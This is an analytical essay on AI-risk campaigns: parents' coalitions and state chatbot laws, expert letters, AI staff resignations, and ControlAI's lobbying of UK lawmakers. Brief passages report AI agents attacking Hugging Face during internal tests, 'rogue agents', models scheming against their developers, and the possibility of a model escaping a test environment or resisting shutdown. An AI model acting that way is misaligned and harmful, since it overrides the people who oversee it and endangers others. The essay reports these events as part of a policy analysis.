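The network described the show in *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, an advertisement for a volunteer. Every other week, the hosts would record a conversation of about an hour on an issue AI raises for families, such as deepfakes or the future of school. The network wanted a parent who was "gravely concerned about AI extinction risk" and could speak clearly and calmly. The volunteer didn't need to be an expert and would give one or two hours a week. Sherman would be executive producer and mentor the hosts, and his staff would send out cameras and microphones,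 help book guests and edit the episodes.

So even a show about extinction was going to start with everyday subjects. A parent might tune in to hear about homework and also hear that AI could kill everyone, from a host who had volunteered because of that risk.

According to the advertisement, the show would have more than 200,000 YouTube subscribers from the first episode, because the network was going to use the existing *For Humanity* channel for all its shows. But those people had subscribed to a podcast about extinction, and nobody knew how many had children at home. A new show for parents has to reach people who have never looked for the subject, and the existing subscribers don't help much with that.

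It is unclear who took the job or how long *Unsafe Mode* ran. The network was short of money when it launched, and a show that relies on volunteers and borrowed staff time is easy to drop. The AI Risk Network kept talking to mothers on its main show, *For Humanity*. In episode 80, Sherman interviewed a mother of five about falling in love with ChatGPT, which is closer than extinction to what worried the parents in Seismic's research.

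### Joining groups that parents had already formed

Parents and religious conservatives were organising against chatbots without help from people worried about superintelligence. *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids* (Lucas, 2025) describes a declaration that more than 50 organisations signed in May 2025, before the press reported Raine's death. In March 2026 a new "pro-family" coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, said it would spend at least $10 million that year (Mitchell, 2026, *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*), which is more than FLI's whole budget for its Protect What's Human advertisements. Fox News reported that the coalition planned targeted advertisements and public education at federal and state level.

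FLI and its partners wrote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* with groups of this kind. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, reports that the coalition drafted it over several in-person workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. It has 33 principles under five headings. The third heading, "Protecting the Human Experience", contains most of what parents' groups wanted:

- Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment, or deprive them of experiences they need in order to grow up.
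- Chatbots must go through safety tests before release, as drugs do, including tests for whether they increase suicidal thoughts.
- An AI must identify itself as an AI, and must not claim experiences it lacks.
- AI must not cause compulsive use through flattery or attachment.

The principles under the first heading, "Keeping Humans in Charge", include the demands of the superintelligence campaigns. They would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, require an off-switch, and forbid systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. The principle on criminal liability for executives connects child safety with preventing catastrophe, because it covers both prohibited products aimed at children and catastrophic harm.

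Parents RISE!, David's Legacy Foundation, the Blessed Mother Family Foundation and Smartphone Free Childhood US signed, along with the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. So did the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The AI Risk Network, which had planned to talk to parents about extinction, also signed, so it now backs the coalition that starts from other concerns.

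FLI has also worked on child safety directly. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

### What parents' campaigns have won

Parents' campaigns have mostly sought laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user and remember what the user has told them. States have passed these laws quickly:

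- **2025:** California passed SB 243, in force since January 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes it as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors.
- **March 2026:** Washington and Oregon passed laws that also cover how companies design chatbots to keep people talking. Washington's law stops a chatbot from building a romantic bond with a minor, or from asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.
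- **By June 2026:** MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws, though it names only eleven. All the laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.
- **September 2026:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law bearing Raine's name. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and makes companies alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. Developers must also publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits.
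- **October 2026:** New York banned twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for under-18s, among them pretending to be human and encouraging secrecy. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to check users' ages. The state can seek penalties of up to $25,000, and a public website will take complaints, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

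Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a large children's advocacy group, called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). In the same story, Gluck warned that several of the banned categories are vague, which makes it hard to tell ordinary friendliness from a violation.

Congress has moved more slowly. In late June the House passed a package of child-safety measures by a large majority. However, the Senate had different versions of some of them, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, covering chatbots among other things, and that several senators called the House package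 "toothless". At the end of October ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

The campaigns don't deserve all the credit for the state laws, partly because AI companies also wanted some of them. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that the two organizations agreed on a joint ballot measure in California in January 2026. Common Sense Media's demands included independent audits, yearly risk assessments and alerts to parents. In March, EPIC and a coalition that included child-safety advocates asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure because they thought its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. OpenAI then supported the September law, which has several of the same provisions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to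 shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

FLI's coalition has an even weaker claim to credit for the early laws. Washington and Oregon acted within four weeks of the declaration, so their bills must have been well under way before anyone signed it. The deaths, the families' lawsuits and years of anger about social media probably mattered much more. Common Sense Media has a better claim in California. In 2025 it lobbied for a bill that originally would have required companies to put their models through a safety audit. Newsom vetoed a weaker version that autumn, and about a year later he signed a law that included audits.

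### Do campaigns enlist parents for a different cause?

Parents who join a campaign about chatbots may find that its organisers care most about superintelligence. Critics say this amounts to using the parents. *The AI Safety Racket*, an article in The Dossier that is openly hostile to AI safety groups, makes this accusation about a bill in Utah.

Utah's HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, protect child users and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Parents testified that chatbots had groomed and psychologically damaged their children. But much of the bill applied only to "frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. Encode, an advocacy group that receives money from FLI and later signed the declaration, had given $10,000 to the sponsor's campaign five days before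 he introduced the bill. The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the session closed in March 2026 without a floor vote on it.

The bill was titled the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act and stated its revenue threshold in the text, so it is hard to call this smuggling, as The Dossier does. A donation made five days earlier doesn't show that anyone bought the bill either, since drafting one usually takes longer than that. But the article does raise a fair question about whether a narrower bill might have passed. Idaho, Georgia and Iowa, which are also conservative, passed narrower laws on companion chatbots in the same half-year. Utah's legislature might have done the same, giving the parents who testified some protection for their children. The White House letter called the whole bill "unfixable", and the passage The Dossier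 quotes doesn't identify which parts the White House objected to most, so nobody can know whether a narrower bill would have succeeded.

Trippenbach and colleagues' advice partly supports the critics. They want campaigners to present each present harm "not as an isolated grievance" but as evidence that AI needs much broader regulation, and to keep pushing after the first laws pass. Parents might well agree if someone explained this to them. The declaration does explain it, placing the ban on superintelligence before the section on children. Its mailing list is less clear, because the link leads to FLI's Protect What's Human site, where the advertising has mostly left out extinction.

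AI companies face the same accusation. Futurism called OpenAI's Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition a front group and said the company was using child safety as a lobbying tool. Parents' groups are attractive allies for organisations on both sides because legislators find them hard to refuse.

The usual reply is that the same rules serve both causes, so nobody is being misled about anything that matters. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* relies largely on Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media to make this case. Weiss compares a chatbot to a child's car seat, which must pass tests before going on sale. Weiss thinks that if companies had to ask what harm a product could do and how to prevent it, the answers would protect other people as well as children. Weiss also credits concern about children with making safety a subject in AI policy at all, when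 much of the discussion had been about beating China.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, is more cautious in the same article. Brundage worries that separate laws for separate dangers will leave gaps, and would prefer federal transparency and auditing rules for the biggest companies that cover risks to children among others. Opponents of regulation have a different complaint about the number of laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills and warns against "moral panic", an argument that Trippenbach and colleagues had predicted nine months earlier. Ambrose still supports transparency, better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

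### What the laws do about loss of control

The reply depends on which rules the states pass. Most of the laws so far govern what a chatbot may say to a child, which has little to do with whether people can control a much more capable system.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it could do about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and procedures for suicidal users | Every state in MultiState's count | Nothing |
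| Bans on romance or other emotional manipulation of minors | Washington, New York and others | Very little, though it makes companies measure how their models manipulate people |
| Yearly risk assessments and independent audits | California | Some, indirectly, by creating auditors and a duty to let them in |
| Safety tests before release | A demand of the declaration | More, if the testers also look for dangerous abilities |
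| Review before development, and a ban on systems that resist shutdown | A demand of the declaration | It addresses the danger directly |

California's audits are the best evidence so far for the view that child safety leads to broader rules. Trippenbach and colleagues had feared that lawmakers would stop at age limits, and California went further. But ABC News reports that the auditors will check whether companies comply with the child-safety law. An auditor could therefore pass a chatbot as safe for a 13-year-old without checking whether the underlying model would try to escape a test environment.

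The laws also cover the wrong systems for this purpose. OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own tests when they attacked Hugging Face. MultiState reports that most of the state laws exempt research applications, developer tools and companies' internal systems, where such an attack is most likely. The exemptions make sense in a law about companionship, but they mean that even if every state copied New York's law, a company could still build and test a dangerous model without breaking it.

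Even Weiss's car-seat test would come too late for some of the danger, because it happens before a product goes on sale, and a company may use a model internally for months before then. The declaration addresses this by asking for tests before chatbots are released and, separately, for review before the *development* of highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control. A parents' group could therefore win the tests without winning the review.

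The child-safety laws can make it easier to ask for inspections of models that companies use only internally. California will soon have auditors who know how to inspect an AI company and state lawyers with experience enforcing rules against one. If its legislature later sends the same auditors to examine internal models, Trippenbach and colleagues will have a real example of oversight spreading in the way they hope.

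## Reaching technologists

People who build AI can help a campaign in ways that parents can't. They can testify that the technology is dangerous, change careers to work on making it safer, or pressure their own companies. They already follow AI closely, so campaigns can reach them with open letters and three-hour interviews that most of the public would ignore.

### Open letters as testimony

Few voters or politicians can judge the technical arguments for themselves, so campaigns ask experts to sign a warning. Organisers must choose between a mild statement, which powerful people are more willing to sign, and a specific demand, which commits signatories to something.

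In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the letter made headlines but did not slow the industry.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of that year were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had almost nothing useful to study. That is a fair objection to a pause for research, but governments could have used the six months to write rules even if the models were weak.

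Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a mild one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no measures. Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis could therefore sign it alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton without promising to do anything differently. The companies continued as before, but ControlAI and MIRI still use the sentence in their campaign messages.

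FLI returned to a specific demand with the Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry among the first to sign, but nobody who runs a leading AI company.

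The signatories didn't all understand the demand in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000. FLI had invited the public to sign, so the larger number measures support for the statement but is weak evidence of expert opinion. No prohibition followed. The statement has so far mainly influenced other campaigns; *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeated both of the statement's conditions five months later.

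### How campaigns use the signatures

Campaigns use expert letters to support claims about the danger, political support and expert opinion in general. In a newsletter, for example, the Future of Life Institute cited Bannon and Rice signing the same text as a sign that both Republicans and Democrats want rules for AI. The two signatures are reasonable evidence that the demand isn't limited to one party, but they don't show how many voters in each party agree.

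FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went further at the launch, saying that 95% of Americans were against a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". In the poll FLI released that day, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark appears to have counted everyone outside that 5% as opposed to a race. The list of signatories doesn't show how many other experts read the statement and declined to sign.

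A survey is better for that purpose. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites one that the research group AI Impacts ran among machine learning researchers in 2022. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. So a campaign can fairly say that the field takes the risk seriously, but the survey doesn't support MIRI's near-certainty.

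Even accurate testimony may not persuade people. Warnings from company leaders did not persuade conservatives in the July 2026 dial tests. A later section reports how self-described experts responded to a talk at Harvard.

### Recruiting through podcasts and career advice

Some campaigners want technologists to change jobs. In Trazzi's account, a short clip introduces the subject, a longer video persuades the viewer to act, and technical podcasts such as *Cognitive Revolution* keep people informed once they work in the field. He thinks people need to encounter the arguments several times. He first heard about the *AI 2027* scenario in a podcast interview, then read it, then watched two videos about it, and understood more each time.

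80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, helps people who are interested in AI safety look for jobs in the field. Its *AI 2027* video ends with a section on what viewers can do, which links to its own careers advice, to BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, and to ControlAI. Robert Miles's video about careers in AI safety also directs viewers to 80,000 Hours' advisers.

There is very little data on how many people change careers. The best figure comes from Abramovitch's informal survey, in which three people credited Miles. Nearly everyone he asked was already in AI safety circles, so the survey can't show what share of viewers changed careers. Trazzi says that an interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led "a lot of people" to join PauseAI, but gives no number.

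At the end of 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had no final measure of its videos' success and wasn't sure what to ask viewers to do.

The cost of each recruit depends on the share of views that lead someone into safety work, which is unknown. If one in every 100,000 views of the *AI 2027* video did so, its 8.9 million views would have produced 89 recruits at about $1,800 each. At one in a million, there would be nine recruits at about $18,000 each. Both rates are invented, and view counts can't show which is closer to the truth. 80,000 Hours could learn more by asking everyone who applies for advice what first got them interested, then asking them a year later where they work.

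### Do recruits end up helping the companies?

Critics object that career advice can supply staff to the companies that campaigns criticise. Safety researchers want access to the most capable models, which those companies have. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism, the charitable movement from which 80,000 Hours grew, has become too close to AI companies. A later section covers funders' financial stakes in these companies.

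Someone who leaves an AI company in protest can end up working for another one. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and now works at Anthropic. His move could be good for safety if Anthropic is more careful, but it also gave one of OpenAI's main competitors an experienced researcher.

Amodei replies that conscientious recruits improve the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers. But Amodei benefits from the argument and names neither the practices nor the companies. Pressure from candidates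 also works only for practices that a competitor can copy without falling behind, so it is unlikely to make anyone stop building superintelligence.

A better reply, which doesn't depend on trusting a chief executive, is that employees see things outsiders can't, and in 2026 some of them spoke up.

### Staff letters, resignations and protests

Outsiders have tried to pressure AI companies directly. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Neither company stopped developing its models.

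Pressure from inside AI companies grew in 2026. In February, researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other, according to Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026). On 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that process.

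The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and more than 1,300 by September. Amodei signed it, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wanted governments to be *able* to slow AI later. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter and stresses that it was "not a call to stop". It was easy to mistake the letter for a call to slow AI now, as ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) did.

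The letter may not count as pressure on the companies, because the signatories addressed the government and their bosses signed too. But it may have helped by making shared concerns public. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. An employee who worries privately may stay quiet for fear of being the only one, and a public list of a thousand colleagues removes that fear.

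Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. He had spent three years researching how to train models, nearly all of it at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were racing because they trusted nobody else to get there first.

Senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

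The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, attributes the post's reach to these replies. By 13 September the post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for one of the February resignations. But Coxon also posted weeks after the news about rogue agents, and *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the post. The endorsements, the incidents and the publicity probably all helped, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

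### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some work while they investigated their rogue agents. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes this as a pause in some evaluations, while Nolan describes it as steps to pause training. OpenAI still started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

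Anthropic first answered Coxon with a statement about its strong safeguards. Then, four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay on pacing, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The essay sets out three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
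2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could build their own successors. He and Coxon agree much more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

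The resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei was clearly moving in this direction before it. He says faster progress and the Hugging Face incident changed his mind, and he doesn't mention Coxon among his reasons. But he does take the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the staff letter, which he had signed in July.

The evaluators also face a version of the staffing problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work beside those employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them, while one who earns as much will depend on people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have legal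 authority. His November proposal would partly address this by making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, but a law wouldn't by itself close the pay gap.

### Why believe people who keep building?

Most of the company leaders who signed warnings kept building more powerful systems. A sceptic can conclude that they don't believe what they signed, or that frightening warnings help them sell an impressive product.

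The signatories reply that stopping alone would achieve nothing. The July letter describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally, and Marks likewise cites commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Someone can consistently believe that a race is dangerous and that dropping out would only hand the lead to a worse company. But every competitor can use the same excuse, which is roughly why Coxon left.

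Coxon's testimony is harder to dismiss as marketing. According to paddo, he left before his first Anthropic shares vested. The company was then preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion. Hubinger and Marks also had little to gain from telling future investors that their employer's product might kill everyone. Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but they could still be wrong, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate.

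Many researchers reject such forecasts or think they are a poor basis for policy. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, but in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) they argue that extreme positions about superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, weaken efforts to govern it. They wrote for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI.

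Campaigners can answer that people can want precautions without accepting the gloomiest forecast. The typical researcher in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction at about 5%, a risk that would be intolerable in almost any other industry. But the survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show what researchers think after the incidents of 2026. Without a survey taken since then, a campaign can more defensibly say that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow AI down than that "experts" want to ban superintelligence.

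## Persuading lawmakers

ControlAI takes the experts' warnings directly to lawmakers, usually one at a time. Its British campaign has five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature on a statement, a public statement in the lawmaker's own words, and action in Parliament. ControlAI compares this to a sales funnel because fewer lawmakers complete each step than the one before.

### Getting a meeting

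ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British lawmakers, first looked for those with a known interest in AI. She recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that this was slow and reached few people. Emailing lawmakers with no known interest worked better than expected. The team keeps writing to those who don't reply, since silence usually means a full inbox, and some lawmakers have thanked García Martínez for persisting. At the end of each meeting, the team asks which colleagues might also be interested.

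Lawmakers accept these briefings partly because they have few staff. An MP typically has three to five, who mostly deal with constituents, and some members of the House of Lords have none. About 80 to 85% of the lawmakers García Martínez met knew only a little about AI, mainly from using a chatbot now and then. A 45-minute briefing let them ask "silly questions" in private, but most of them were hearing the argument for extinction risk from a campaigner and knew too little about AI to evaluate it.

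### What happens in the briefing

García Martínez starts by handing lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and letting them read the list of signatories. This gives the adviser an authority to rely on, whereas one who simply says that AI could kill everyone has to prove it on the spot. Some lawmakers are surprised that Bill Gates or the heads of AI companies signed the statement. They then want to know what worries these people, and the adviser can explain how AI systems work and why their makers don't fully understand them.

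The adviser also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. To show that voters care, the team brings press articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned. In that poll, 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them.

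Lawmakers and their staff raise several objections:

- **The chief executives are exaggerating to attract investors.** The adviser answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares to speak out.
- **AI isn't that impressive.** One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. García Martínez describes experiments in which AI systems schemed against their developers, but jokes that watching a robot do a backflip works better than any pitch.
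- **A company's board would stop a dangerous project.** The adviser asks whether boards always prevent harm.
- **One lawmaker can't do anything about it.** A lawmaker once interrupted a briefing to say this, and García Martínez now suggests something specific to do much earlier in the meeting.

British lawmakers rarely tell visitors that a meeting was unhelpful, so García Martínez pays little attention to their compliments and looks at what they do next, such as introducing a colleague or signing the statement.

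### What lawmakers sign

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have said "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It praises specialised AI for helping science, medicine and public services but warns that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It calls on the United Kingdom to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

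The statement's wording makes it easier to sign than it first appears. A lawmaker can agree that experts have warned of extinction without having a view on how likely it is, and can ask the government to keep a promise without opposing its policy. The sentence about national and global security commits them to more. But the statement doesn't ask for the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants, so signing it doesn't show that a lawmaker would vote for one.

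MPs and staffers who saw the statement early on told ControlAI that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it. García Martínez later admitted in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* to having sometimes believed them, and concluded that campaigners should need a lot of evidence before they give up a message they care about. The signatures are good evidence that the word doesn't put off every politician who has had it explained in person. They are much weaker evidence of how people react to the word in an advertisement, where there are only a few seconds to explain it and the audience hasn't agreed to a meeting.

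ControlAI counts lawmakers' signatures to measure its progress. According to *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, staff can ask for a signature at the end of every briefing, and each new name makes the next lawmaker more willing to sign. The count is also clear enough that ControlAI can tell a new graduate to "make it go up". The paper argues that this leaves no danger of staff fooling themselves about their progress. That seems too confident, because a milder statement would collect more signatures without bringing a ban any closer.

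### Where the signatures came from

The fullest analysis of the numbers comes from lgonza and a co-author, who published it on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and was able to comment on a draft. lgonza and the co-author disclose these ties and invite criticism.

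They report that 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026, after 16 months by their count. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three policy advisers did this work, out of a ControlAI staff of 9 to 15. The advisers held more than 160 meetings and had a conversion rate of about 48.5%.

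Dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings gives 78%, which is much too high as a conversion rate because many lawmakers signed without a meeting. The 48.5% counts only people who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI. It allows a rough estimate of where the signatures came from:

- Signatures that followed a meeting: 160 × 0.485 ≈ 78
- Signatures without one: 125 − 78 = 47

So meetings can account for about six in ten signatures, though the share may be somewhat lower because some meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff. García Martínez's records give a similar share. By February 2026 the team had given 126 first briefings to lawmakers in person. At the same rate, those briefings would yield about 61 signatures, and the campaign then had just over 100 supporters.

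The other 47 or so signed by email, or in person before their meeting started. Many probably signed because their colleagues had. García Martínez found the first signature the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to be alone on the list. Progress was then steady until the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, who began introducing other lawmakers to the team.

The conversion rate also seems to have risen. In May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, García Martínez put it at one in three. A year later the overall rate was 48.5%, which implies that about 60% of the lawmakers briefed after May 2025 signed, if none of those briefed earlier signed later. But some of the earlier group may have taken months to decide, in which case the rate for the later briefings was lower.

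Even an accurate conversion rate would not measure persuasion alone. It leaves out everyone who ignored ControlAI's emails, and a lawmaker who agrees to spend 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI may already be inclined to agree. lgonza and the co-author accept that some signatories might have reached the same view without a briefing, since AI risk was in the news. They still think ControlAI was the main cause, because they found no comparable group of lawmakers elsewhere.

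Signatures have come more slowly since the first year. The campaign passed 100 supporters by early December 2025, then took five months to add at most 25 more. At the end of July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125", and ControlAI has the same figure on its home page. The most willing lawmakers may have signed already, or the advisers may have moved on to harder requests. In September more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). At least four of them, including Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, had also signed the milder statement.

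### Emails from constituents

ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. By May 2026 the British subscribers had used its online tool to send lawmakers over 10,000 emails. lgonza and a co-author estimate that these emails led directly to 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At that rate, the 2,000 or so emails prompted by Siliconversations' video would have led to one or two signatures.

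ControlAI says on its home page that lawmakers support the campaign partly because they have received thousands of messages "from people like you". By the estimate above, only 4 to 8% of the signatures came directly from emails. Emails may also have helped indirectly. García Martínez believes that MPs took the subject more seriously once constituents raised it, so some who signed after a meeting might not have agreed to meet without the emails. But most of the emailing began in the second half of 2025, when the campaign already had many supporters.

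The emails can be worth sending even with a low return, because once the tool exists, another thousand take ControlAI very little extra work, while a briefing usually takes two advisers' time. Andrea counts more than 160,000 messages across the two countries, which means most have gone to American lawmakers. Nobody has published an estimate of what those achieved.

### From a signature to a speech

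Miotti and colleagues write that politicians aren't impressed by an expert who signed a warning once and then went quiet, because politicians would expect someone who feared the end of humanity to keep talking about it. The same objection applies to a lawmaker who signs ControlAI's statement and does nothing more.

ControlAI therefore also began counting public declarations. A written or spoken remark qualifies if the lawmaker made it after a ControlAI briefing and it refers explicitly to AI extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence. When the campaign had 120 supporters, it had recorded 21 declarations in Britain, about one for every six supporters.

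The statement asks only for regulation, but some signatories have gone well beyond it. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who signed it, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should be able to agree on prohibiting superintelligence (Browne, 2026).

Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who campaigns with ControlAI, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". A lawmaker who wants Britain to build more of its own AI can sign the statement without contradiction, because it praises useful AI. But such a lawmaker might not accept every limit needed to enforce a ban.

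The last step is action in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, another signatory, opened a short debate in the Lords on whether the government was keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable". His question quoted a warning about autonomous AI from the head of the security service MI5, according to the House of Lords Library. A second Lords debate that month was about an international moratorium. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed, later proposed emergency shutdown powers and a bill banning superintelligence. ControlAI helped draft both.

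### Comparison with eight other British campaigns

It is hard to judge 125 signatures without knowing what other campaigns have achieved. lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns that differed in size, method and subject. The staff figures are estimates of how many full-time workers dealt with politicians.

| Campaign and start | Support | Time | Staff | What supporters did |
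|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | about 3 | Signed a public statement |
| Zero Hour (2020) | 192 MPs, 54 peers | about 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed the Climate and Nature Bill |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on leaving the EU |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | 80, after a peak above 130 | 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a group with broad principles |
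| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | about 50 | about 3 years | 0.5–2, informally | Signed letters against net zero policies |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge (2025) | 1,152 local councillors | about 2 months | 1–3 | Filled in an online pledge |
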